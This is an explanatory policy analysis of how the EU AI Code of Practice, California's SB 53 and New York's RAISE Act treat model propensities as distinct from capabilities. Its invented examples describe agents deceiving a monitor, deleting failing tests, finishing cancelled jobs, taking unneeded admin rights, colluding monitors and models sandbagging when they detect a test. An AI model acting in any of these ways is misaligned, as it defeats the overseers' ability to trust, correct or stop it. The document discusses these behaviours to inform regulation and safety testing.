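# How the EU AI Code of Practice, California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat model propensities

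## Model propensities and the three instruments

The European Union, California and New York have adopted rules for companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The EU's rules are in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, and in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which gives developers a way to comply with the Act. California's are in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York's are in the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). All three sets of rules concern rare harms on a very large scale, such as those that could result if a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

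Whether such a harm happens depends partly on what a model can do and partly on how it tends to behave when nobody has asked for anything harmful. What does each instrument require a developer to do about that tendency, as distinct from the ability?

### Capability, propensity and affordance

A model's capability is what it can do when testers draw out its full ability. Its propensity, or disposition, is how often and under what conditions it tends to behave in a certain way. Its affordances are what its set-up lets it do, given its tools, its permissions and how closely people oversee it.

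An invented example shows the difference between capability and propensity. A company runs an AI agent that writes software, and a separate program, the monitor, reads the record of the agent's work and flags anything suspicious. Testers tell the agent to make a forbidden change without the monitor flagging it, and it succeeds in 80% of runs. When they give it ordinary work without that instruction, it still makes a forbidden change that the monitor doesn't flag in 0.5% of runs. The 80% measures capability and the 0.5% measures propensity.

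Two hundred runs are enough to measure the 80% to within about six percentage points. But the testers chose the wording of the instruction, and a better prompt or a little extra training might have produced 95%. Most of the work therefore goes into elicitation, which means bringing out everything the model can do, and a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to do this.

To measure the 0.5% rate, testers cannot tell the agent to produce the behaviour, because they need to observe what it does unasked. They need many runs of realistic work in varied situations. If the true rate is one run in 200, a test of 200 runs has a 37% chance of finding no cases (0.995^200 ≈ 0.37). Testers need roughly 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and about 19,000 to estimate the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

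The rate also depends on the test conditions. The same agent might deceive the monitor in 3% of runs when its task is nearly impossible and in none when its instructions mention that a person will read the record. If the model can tell a test from real work, the rate may not apply to real work at all.

The safeguards also differ. Suppose the agent does a million runs a day, and in one run out of 10,000 a user asks it to deceive the monitor. The agent would succeed in about 80 of those 100 runs. In the remaining runs, at a rate of 0.5%, it would deceive the monitor about 5,000 times without being asked. A filter that screens users' requests could stop most of the 80 but none of the 5,000, because no user requested them. To prevent those, the company has to retrain the model, check its work in ways that are harder to fool, or take away some of its permissions.

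The unasked rate depends on both capability and propensity. If the agent succeeds as often when it tries unasked as when it is instructed, it must be trying in about 0.625% of runs, because 80% of 0.625% is 0.5%. Retraining that cut the attempts to a tenth would lower the unasked rate to 0.05% and leave the capability score at 80%. A successor that tried equally often but fooled the monitor every time would have an unasked rate of 0.625%. A developer that tracked only capability would miss the improvement from retraining, and one that tracked only the unasked rate could not tell whether a rise came from more skill or more attempts.

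Affordances determine the effect of each attempt. If the agent can write only to a test copy of the software, or if a person has to approve each change, few of the 5,000 forbidden changes reach a live system, even though both percentages stay the same. A developer can tighten affordances in an afternoon without retraining the model, and a customer can loosen them just as quickly by giving the agent wider permissions than the developer tested.

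### The EU: Article 55 and a voluntary code

The binding European rules are in the AI Act itself. Article 55 applies to providers (developers that place a model on the EU market) of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models. A model is presumed to have those capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The provider of a model above this threshold must notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

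Article 55 imposes four duties on these providers. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources". They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The article does not define what counts as a source of risk, but the Code largely does.

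Article 56 of the EU AI Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. Three working groups of independent experts, chaired and vice-chaired by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), produced the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency and copyright, and all three can be downloaded from its web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

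The safety chapter concerns far fewer companies than the other two chapters. In a statement on the AI Act website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, the Code's drafters said they wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. They also doubted that the 10^25 threshold would keep working as intended. It may have suited the time when the Act passed, when only a handful of models crossed it, but training runs have grown since.

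Signing the Code is voluntary. As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several others are small firms that may never train a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter affects fewer developers than the list includes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

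A developer that has not signed the Code must still meet every obligation in Article 55. It cannot use the Code to prove compliance, which the Commission says brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. Instead, it must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means", as xAI now has to do for transparency and copyright. This could matter a good deal for propensities, because signatories have accepted a text that treats a model's tendencies as a source of systemic risk. A developer outside the Code could argue that "sources" in Article 55 has a narrower meaning, but it would have to argue this before the Commission, which has already endorsed the wider one.

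The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Society for Computers and Law's notice *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 2027 as the start of enforcement for models already on the market when the duties began.

### California: SB 53

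SB 53 is a statute that binds the companies it covers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds a chapter called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to the state's Business and Professions Code. The act addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain listed kinds of conduct.

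The statute covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use at least that much computing power, before it has anything to release.

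A frontier developer's duties then depend on its revenue. Those whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers", so a small laboratory that belongs to a large company is "large" too. Large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, which include reporting critical safety incidents.

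These definitions may change. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review them every year and recommend changes to the Legislature. The Legislature also found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### New York: a law signed twice

New York has replaced the first version of the RAISE Act, but much of the commentary describes that version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. According to a law-firm note on JD Supra, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or on its outputs, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

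New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon revise it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. For the RAISE Act, this was Senate bill S8828. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on 8 January 2026, the Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of that year's laws, according to the legislative tracker BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported the signing as an expansion, while AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* described the amendment as a narrowing that brought the state closer to California. Both descriptions are fair, because the amendment created a new office in the Department of Financial Services and required large developers to register, but also dropped the computing-cost tests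 and the distillation clause.

Removing the distillation clause matters for propensities because a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up that model's habits as well as its skills. Under the current text, a distilled model is covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

S8828 repealed and replaced the whole first article. The new article's definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident, frontier model and large frontier developer are almost word for word the same as SB 53's, including the $500 million revenue threshold. It adds a rule that the law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", and an exemption for accredited colleges and universities in the state that are doing academic research on AI.

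A9449, sponsored by Alex Bores, is the Assembly's version of S8828. The New York State Assembly's *A09449 Summary* lists the two bills as the same, and their prints share a drafting number and identical wording. The definitions in the state's codified law, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), also match and carry a note that they take effect on 1 January 2027.

The original RAISE Act was due to take effect ninety days after its signing. Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1424* (2026), a copy of one of its sections, gives the effective date as 19 March 2026. Going by the printed dates, the original was in force for eight days before Hochul signed the amendment replacing it. The amendment moved the effective date to 1 January 2027, the same day the new article replaces the old, so no developer will have to comply with the original wording.

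### Who falls under which

The thresholds produce some uneven results. The table shows them for three hypothetical developers, each offering its model in both the EU and New York, assuming the RAISE Act is in effect.

| Training computation | Annual revenue | Article 55 of the AI Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 operations | $2 billion | Applies, by presumption | Do not apply |
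| 2 × 10^26 operations | $100 million | Applies, by presumption | Apply, with the shorter list of duties |
| 2 × 10^26 operations | $2 billion | Applies, by presumption | Apply in full |

All three instruments set their scope by scale, as a stand-in for capability, and a model's behaviour is not part of any of these tests. A model trained with 10^24 operations that deceived its monitors in a tenth of all runs would fall outside both state laws, and the EU duties would apply to it only if the Commission designated it. Propensities can affect only what a covered developer has to do.

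### The word "propensities"

The Code uses "propensities" throughout its safety chapter, in the list of things that can give rise to systemic risk and in the instructions for evaluating models. The word does not appear in SB 53, even in the Legislature's findings, or in the ten sections of the enacted RAISE Act as printed by the New York State Assembly. Neither law uses "tendency" or "affordance" either. "Capabilities" appears only once in the operative provisions of each law, in the paragraph on the thresholds that a large developer must define.

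Although the state laws omit the word, they can be read either way on whether developers must consider propensities. Their definitions describe a foreseeable and material risk from things a model might do, such as evading its developer's control or using deception to defeat monitoring. A developer can hardly estimate the risk that a model will evade control without some idea of how often it would try, which corresponds to the 0.5% in the invented example. But the one paragraph on the purpose of a large developer's thresholds mentions capabilities alone, and a developer that measured only the 80% could cite it.

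## Which dispositions each instrument names as a source of risk

Article 55 of the AI Act leaves the sources of systemic risk undefined. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues define a source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, "alone or in combination with other factors". Appendix 1.3 lists 14 model capabilities, ten model propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances that may be sources. California and New York have no comparable list. Their laws cover model behaviour mainly through the definition of catastrophic risk and through one duty about models that a developer uses internally.

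### The ten propensities in the Code

The Code defines propensities as a model's "inclinations or tendencies" to show certain behaviours or patterns. Appendix 1.3.2 names ten but gives few illustrations, so the deployed models in these examples are invented.

1. Misalignment with human intent. A programmer asks an agent to fix some code until every test passes, and the agent deletes the tests that fail.
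2. Misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights. A landlord asks which tenants are likely to complain, and the model compiles a file on their health and politics. It has done what the landlord wanted.
3. A tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways, for example to manipulate or deceive. A sales assistant tells customers that an offer ends tonight when it doesn't.
4. A tendency to "hallucinate", to produce misinformation or to obscure sources. A legal research tool cites a judgment that no court ever gave.
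5. Discriminatory bias. A recruitment tool gives the same CV a lower score when the name at the top changes.
6. Lack of performance reliability. An accounting agent reads an invoice correctly nine times and misplaces the decimal point on the tenth.
7. Lawlessness. An agent researching a rival company's prices logs in to the rival's network with a leaked password.
8. "Goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking". An operator cancels a job and the agent finishes it in the background, or it gives itself administrator rights that the job doesn't need.
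9. "Colluding" with other AI models or systems. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it checks lets through changes that it would have flagged from anyone else.
10. Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems. Two agents working on one database keep undoing each other's changes until it fails.

Lawlessness needs a definition because a model has no legal duties of its own to break. The Code defines it as acting without reasonable regard to the duties that the law would place on a person in the same position, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. Including protected interests makes the definition broad. An agent that reads a patient's medical file while looking for a phone number could meet it even if no statute fits its conduct exactly.

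The drafters put "hallucinate", "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding" in quotation marks, presumably to use the field's terms without claiming that models want things. A developer therefore doesn't need to settle whether its model has goals in any deep sense. A model that regularly acquires permissions it doesn't need falls under item 8.

### How a signatory uses the lists

In these examples, one programmer loses some tests and one company has its prices read, neither of which is a systemic risk as it stands. Measure 2.1 of the Code sets out how a signatory uses a model's characteristics to compile a list of systemic risks.

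The signatory first compiles risks that could stem from the model and might be systemic, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must take into account serious incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models, which the glossary defines as models with materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. The signatory then analyses the characteristics of each risk, including its sources, and considers the ten propensities at this step. It uses this analysis to decide which risks are systemic. Whatever it decides, it must add the four risks specified in Appendix 1.4.

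The appendix describes its entries as "non-exhaustive, potential" sources. A signatory may therefore conclude that its model's tendency to hallucinate poses no systemic risk, but it can't ignore a tendency merely because the list omits it.

Sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is not among the ten listed propensities. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a think tank, points to conversations with sycophantic models that in some cases led users to delusions and self-harm. Appendix 1.1 gives public mental health as an example of a risk that signatories must draw on when they compile their list, so a signatory with a sycophantic model would still have to consider that tendency.

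Signatories still have considerable discretion. Measure 2.1 requires them to analyse "relevant characteristics" of each risk, but not to make a written finding on each of the ten propensities. The main constraint is a recital in which signatories agree to read Appendix 1 in good faith where its meaning is in doubt. Leaving out collusion would be hard to defend for a developer that uses one copy of its model to monitor another, but might be reasonable for one whose model only answers questions one at a time.

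### Deception and evasion as capabilities

Appendix 1.3.1 lists capabilities, including offensive cyber skills and the ability to help with weapons. It also includes capabilities "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive", capabilities to evade human oversight, and "self-reasoning", which covers a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated. Deception appears on both lists, because the drafters also give it as an example of using capabilities in harmful ways.

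The software agent in the earlier invented example shows why both entries are useful. Its 80% success rate under instruction is evidence about its capability to deceive, and its 0.5% rate in ordinary work is evidence about its tendency to use that capability harmfully. A developer that looked only at the capability could show that today's model isn't skilled enough to fool the monitor, without checking whether it tries. If it was trying and failing, its successor might have the same tendency and enough skill to succeed.

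The drafters name evading oversight only as a capability. It still seems to fall under the propensity to deploy capabilities in harmful ways, since deceiving and manipulating are only examples of that propensity. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Matthias Samwald and colleagues, gives some support for this reading. Its glossary defined deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and it included evading oversight by underperforming when the model detects a test.

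The third list, of affordances and other sources, includes the level of human oversight, access to tools and interactions with other AI systems. A single forbidden change that a monitor misses can therefore involve all three lists, and a signatory that records it under only one has an incomplete account of its cause.

### Loss of control

Appendix 1.4 specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must identify for its model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each identified risk, the signatory must write scenarios in which it materialises, analyse it, test for it and decide whether it is acceptable.

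Of the systemic risks specified in the EU Code of Practice, loss of control depends most on dispositions. The Code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists the things it may emerge from. Three of these are on the Code's list of propensities: misalignment with human intent or values, resistance to goal modification, and power-seeking behaviour. Self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI systems are capabilities, and deception is both.

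A signatory must consider these propensities even if it believes at the outset that its model is harmless. For example, a developer that believes its model has no tendency to seek power must still analyse loss of control and support that belief with evidence. Bias, hallucination, unreliability, lawlessness, collusion and conflict between models matter only if the signatory finds that they contribute to one of the four specified risks or to another systemic risk that it has identified itself.

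The risks from weapons and cyber offence depend mostly on what a model enables people to do. Propensity affects these risks mainly through refusal, since a model that can explain how to make a pathogen is less dangerous if it reliably declines to. But Appendix 1.3.2 does not list a tendency to comply with harmful requests. Developers usually treat refusal as a safeguard because people who want the information will try to get round it.

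Harmful manipulation is harder to classify. It covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A model that manipulated its users unprompted and on a large scale could arguably fall within it. But most of the text is about "significantly enhancing capabilities" for persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, which suggests a person or group using the model as a tool.

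### Whether a disposition alone can be a systemic risk

The AI Act limits how far the Code can go. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain (the businesses that build on a model and sell what they build). Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Neither definition mentions propensities. Appendix 1.2 of the Code repeats all three conditions as "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk.

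The recruitment tool from the list of propensities probably fails this test. The impact could be large, since thousands of employers might use products built on one biased model, and each product would inherit the bias. But a much weaker model could rank CVs with the same bias, so the risk does not seem specific to high-impact capabilities. One could reply that employers chose the model because it was so capable, so its capability explains its reach. That reply fits poorly with the Code, which lists dependence on reach separately, among characteristics that merely contribute to a risk being systemic.

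Resistance to shutdown meets this test more easily. If a model can't do much with a computer, its resistance is a nuisance, because an operator can close the program. Resistance becomes dangerous in a model that can copy itself, find security holes or mislead its operator. The risk therefore comes from high-impact capabilities, and the disposition affects how likely that risk is to materialise.

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, and the Code's recital on interpretation directs signatories to that definition when Appendix 1 is unclear. Two models with the same capabilities can therefore pose different systemic risks if one attempts forbidden actions ten times as often as the other.

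Sycophancy is a less clear case than the recruitment tool or resistance to shutdown. Simple chatbots can flatter people, but drawing someone into a delusion over weeks of conversation may take fluency and memory that only advanced models have. A developer and the AI Office could reasonably disagree about whether the risk is specific to advanced models.

A risk that comes only from a model's disposition is probably not systemic under the Code, because Article 3(65) of the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. A disposition can still determine whether a risk that also needs those capabilities is large or small. The Code's glossary says that a source may give rise to systemic risk "alone", and a regulator could cite that word to argue that a bad enough disposition suffices. That argument looks weaker, because a voluntary code can't widen a definition in the Act, and the same recital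 on interpretation refers signatories back to Article 3(65).

### From the first draft to the final list

Large-scale discrimination was on the mandatory list for part of the drafting, and its removal shows how the limit in Article 3(65) was applied. Across the drafts, the list of propensities changed little, but the duties attached to it became weaker.

The Code's first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The first draft listed six types of systemic risk: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination, according to *EU's draft AI Code*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm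 RPC, describes "dangerous model propensities" that included misalignment, bias and lack of reliability, and lists deception among the "dangerous" capabilities.

By December the drafters had dropped the word "dangerous" and moved deception. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included a tendency to "deceive" among its nine propensities and left both deception and evading oversight off its list of capabilities. It also used firmer wording, committing signatories "to considering" each listed propensity when they analysed a risk. Five risks were mandatory. The drafters defined one of them, large-scale illegal discrimination, as coming from "model propensities" and excluded intentional misuse, which made it the closest the Code ever came to a purely dispositional risk. Another, "loss of human oversight", covered evading oversight, a tendency to "deceive" and the automation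 of AI research.

The drafters made their largest changes in the third draft, in March 2025:

- They removed discrimination from the mandatory risks and put it in a list of other risks "for potential consideration".
- They added deception and evading oversight to the capabilities. The plain tendency to "deceive" became a tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways, with deception as an example.
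- They inserted "harmful" before "resistance to goal modification". A model that resists a thief's attempt to strip out its safety training would presumably no longer count.
- They dropped "security" from the item on reliability and listed weak infrastructure security with the affordances.
- They replaced the commitment to consider each propensity with a statement that the listed items "are treated as potential sources" of systemic risk.

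The final text of July 2025 lists ten propensities because the drafters split misalignment with intent from misalignment with values. They also added misinformation and the obscuring of sources to the item on hallucination, and described the lists as non-exhaustive. However, they removed the word "propensity" from the definitions of two mandatory risks. In the third draft, loss of control covered "capabilities and propensities" and harmful manipulation expressly included "the propensity of models to manipulate". The final definition of loss of control adds power-seeking but no longer expressly mentions evading human oversight.

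The public record only partly shows who asked for these changes. The drafters received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second, and in the third they summarised the reasons for their changes without naming respondents. They changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control", which they said stakeholders had found clearer. They said they had focused the mandatory risks on those specific to high-impact capabilities, and that other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, dealt better with some of the rest. They gave no reason for softening the item on deception or for adding "harmful".

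Torchio and Goodgeri report that industry, and foreign companies in particular, opposed strict risk measures and repeatedly said they might not sign, and that the US administration also tried to influence the text. Critics of the two-tier list argued that it contradicted the Act by making serious harms optional, and they accused the drafters of the third version of putting corporate interests above human rights. None of this links a particular edit to a particular lobby.

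The second draft still listed discrimination among the mandatory risks, although Torchio and Goodgeri date its demotion to that draft. The final Code still distinguishes in part between systemic risks, though they welcome it for no longer doing so. Four specified risks remain compulsory, and signatories must identify the others themselves. Critics did gain a requirement that signatories draw on non-discrimination as an example when they compile their list, whereas the third draft offered it only for potential consideration. Torchio and Goodgeri want the AI Office to add discrimination to Appendix 1 in a future revision, and the next review is due by 2027.

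In a note in the Code's second draft, the AI Office also suggested that the lists of risks might belong in its own guidelines instead, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code. It did not suggest moving the list of propensities. The final Code kept both the risks and the propensities in Appendix 1.

### Conduct in the state laws

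SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover a much shorter list of behaviours. Both laws define catastrophic risk by its scale and require that the harm arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things. The wording is the same in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California bill for a hearing on 11 September 2025.

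One kind of conduct is giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This depends mainly on capability and normally involves a person who asked for the help. Another is conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. The third is evading the control of the developer or user.

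The states' provision on unsupervised crime resembles lawlessness in the Code, since both depend on how the law would treat a person who did the same thing. The state version is far narrower, so an agent that breached a duty of confidentiality or ignored competition law could be lawless under the Code but would fall outside the state definition. Theft and murder normally require intent, but neither state's definition explains whether a developer must find something like intent in the model or may assume it.

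Whether an agent's conduct qualifies depends on human supervision, even when someone requested the crime. If a criminal tells an agent to attack a power company and leaves it to work alone, its conduct may qualify. If he directs every step, that is arguably human supervision, and the conduct may not qualify. An agent that starts an attack nobody requested qualifies more clearly. The provision therefore covers some requested behaviour as well as unrequested behaviour, so a developer that measured only propensity would miss part of it.

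Evading control is the state laws' closest equivalent to loss of control in the Code. The state laws do not specify what might lead a model to evade control, so they do not list misalignment, power-seeking or resistance to goal modification as separate risks. A developer that considered these would have to treat them as causes of evasion.

Unsupervised crime and evasion are behaviours, but they count under the laws only as part of a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm in one incident. If the agent's 5,000 unrequested and undetected changes a day each caused $300,000 of damage on a different customer's system, the daily total would be $1.5 billion. That is above the laws' $1 billion threshold for property damage, but no single change would come near it. The developer would have to argue about whether a shared cause made the changes one incident. Under the Code, a risk is more likely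 to be systemic if it compounds or cascades.

Foreseeability is also a difficulty, because neither law's definition settles how to judge it. A developer that has seen its model escape a test environment can hardly claim that a later escape was unforeseeable. A developer that never looked for such behavior could make that claim more easily, though a court might well ask what a reasonable developer would have foreseen.

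The exclusions do little to narrow the behavioural parts of the definition. The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form, which matters mainly for weapons. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm done in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

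### Circumventing oversight inside the company

One provision in both laws comes closer to the Code's concern with propensities. It requires a large developer's frontier AI framework to cover catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A model used internally may have access to the company's code and computers long before any customer uses it, so its behaviour there can matter more than its behaviour in a chat window.

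The duty covers what happens when a model gets round its overseers, so it is wider than the paragraph on thresholds, which mentions only capabilities. A developer can't satisfy it just by showing that its thresholds track what a model can do. The duty still concerns only catastrophic risk, so minor evasions count only as evidence of something worse. In the EU, Torchio and Goodgeri criticise the final Code for having no mitigation measures aimed at models in internal use or awaiting release, although signatories agree to assess risk throughout a model's life.

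California's legislators also narrowed their text to meet objections. One of the changes that the committee's analysis lists as made "to address opposition concerns" folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. The three kinds of conduct probably began, at least in part, as a list of capabilities, which would explain why the law's central definition includes so much behaviour while its thresholds mention none. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. The analysis does not identify which of these opponents wanted this change.

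The table compares the dispositions in the Code with the state provisions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a column because their relevant wording matches, and every entry in that column depends on a link to catastrophic risk.

| Disposition | Code: list of sources | Code: specified risks | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | Propensity | Loss of control | Not named |
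| Deception | Capability, and example of a propensity | Loss of control; harmful manipulation | Named only in the definition of a reportable incident |
| Evading oversight or control | Capability | Not named, but may lead to loss of control | Named in catastrophic risk and in the internal-use duty |
| Resistance to goal modification, power-seeking | Propensity | Loss of control | Covered only if it amounts to evading control |
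| Lawlessness | Propensity | Not named | Unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Manipulating people | Capability, and example of a propensity | Harmful manipulation | Covered only as unsupervised extortion or theft |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | Not named; mandatory in the second draft | Not named |
| Hallucination, unreliability | Propensity | Not named | Not named |
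| Collusion or conflict with other models | Propensity | Not named | Not named |

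## What developers must test about a model's dispositions

A developer does not have to measure a disposition just because a code or law names it as a source of risk. Signatories to the Code must test their models under Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3, which set a high standard for testing but leave some doubt about whether the testing must cover propensities. The two state laws prescribe no tests and leave the choice to the developer.

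### The tests in Measure 3.2

Signatories must run model evaluations for every systemic risk they identify, always including loss of control and the other three specified risks. Under Measure 3.2, these evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art" and must assess the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Samwald and colleagues say the state of the art goes beyond "best practice", their term for the methods that developers of such models already accept as best. A signatory therefore can't justify a weak test of its model's tendencies by showing that its competitors use the same one.

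The measure also requires open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This matters more for dispositions than for skills, because a developer can list in advance the skills that would help a model break into a network, but not every odd thing a model might do unasked. For example, testers might give the software agent from the earlier example a month of ordinary maintenance work, read its records and find that it had been switching off the logging whenever a job ran slowly, which nobody would have written a test question for.

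The measure's example methods include question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a particular flaw. Developers can use model organisms to check their tests. If a developer trains a copy of its agent to sabotage one run in 100 and its tests miss the sabotage, then finding no sabotage in the real agent is little evidence that there is none.

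Appendix 3 applies only to a signatory's full risk assessment. The signatory must carry this out before it places a model on the market, and again if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's risks being acceptable no longer holds, for example because the model's propensities have materially changed. During the rest of development, it runs "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points it chooses, such as an amount of training computation or a new set of tools. These evaluations don't have to meet Appendix 3, although the signatory must investigate further if the results warrant it. A company's own engineers may therefore use a model for months, with the model able to access the company's code, while it undergoes only the lighter tests.

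### Whether testing capabilities is enough

The words "and/or" in Measure 3.2 allow two readings. On a permissive reading, a signatory may choose which of the four things to assess, so testing only capabilities is enough. Other parts of the Code give this reading some support. The drafters wrote "and" where they wanted everything covered, as in the requirement that a Model Report describe a model's "capabilities, propensities, and affordances". Appendix 3.4 requires enough engineering support to fix faults that might cause "artificially lowered capability estimates", but there is no equivalent requirement for propensities. Letting signatories choose also makes sense for some risks. To judge whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, a developer needs to know what the model can explain, and how often it brings up the subject unasked hardly matters.

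A strict reading relies on recital (i), in which signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Loss of control is difficult to assess because it depends so much on dispositions, and Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate its probability as well as its severity. The software agent fooled the monitor 80% of the time when instructed to, so its chance of doing so unasked could be anywhere from zero to about 80%. A signatory that hasn't tested how often the agent tries unasked has no basis for its estimate.

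Appendix 3.3 also supports the strict reading. It requires signatories to test whether their safety mitigations work, and to test more thoroughly the more their decision about the model relies on them. If a developer's main mitigation is training that makes the agent less inclined to deceive, the developer can test it only by measuring how often the agent still deceives.

Even on the strict reading, capability tests could sometimes be enough. A model may be so poor at planning, hacking and deceiving that its inclinations make no difference, and recital (a) accepts less advanced methods where they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. Alternatively, a developer could assume the worst about its model's dispositions and show that its safeguards would still hold. For the software agent, this would mean planning for an attempt in every run, or about 800,000 undetected changes in a day of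 a million runs, and showing that no change reaches a live system without a person's approval. This avoids having to measure rare behaviour, but the developer gains nothing from having a well-behaved model, and the approach would be hard to sustain for an agent that customers buy because it works alone.

The strict reading seems better when applied to a developer that relies on its model behaving well. On that reading, "and/or" gives a signatory a choice for each risk, but for loss of control the choice must include propensities. The permissive reading is still arguable, because a recital only guides interpretation and can't easily turn "or" into "and". The AI Office could settle the question, since recital (i) also ties the Code's meaning to the Office's guidance on the Act.

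### What it means to elicit a propensity

Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation. The glossary defines elicitation as technical work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, so that testers can measure the full range of these that the model can likely attain. But it is hard to enhance a propensity without changing what the model does unasked, which is what testers want to know.

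The definition makes more sense for propensities if testers vary the circumstances and never ask for the behaviour. They can make the task harder, widen the agent's permissions, set a deadline or leave a password within its reach, and then count how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose the software agent makes an undetected forbidden change in 3% of runs when its task is nearly impossible and in about 0.22% of all other runs. If a tenth of its tasks are nearly impossible, the overall rate is 0.5%. For a customer whose tasks are nearly impossible half the time, the rate is 1.6%, which at a million runs a day means about 16,000 cases instead of 5,000. A developer that reported only the 0.5% average for its own mix of tasks would understate the rate for that customer.

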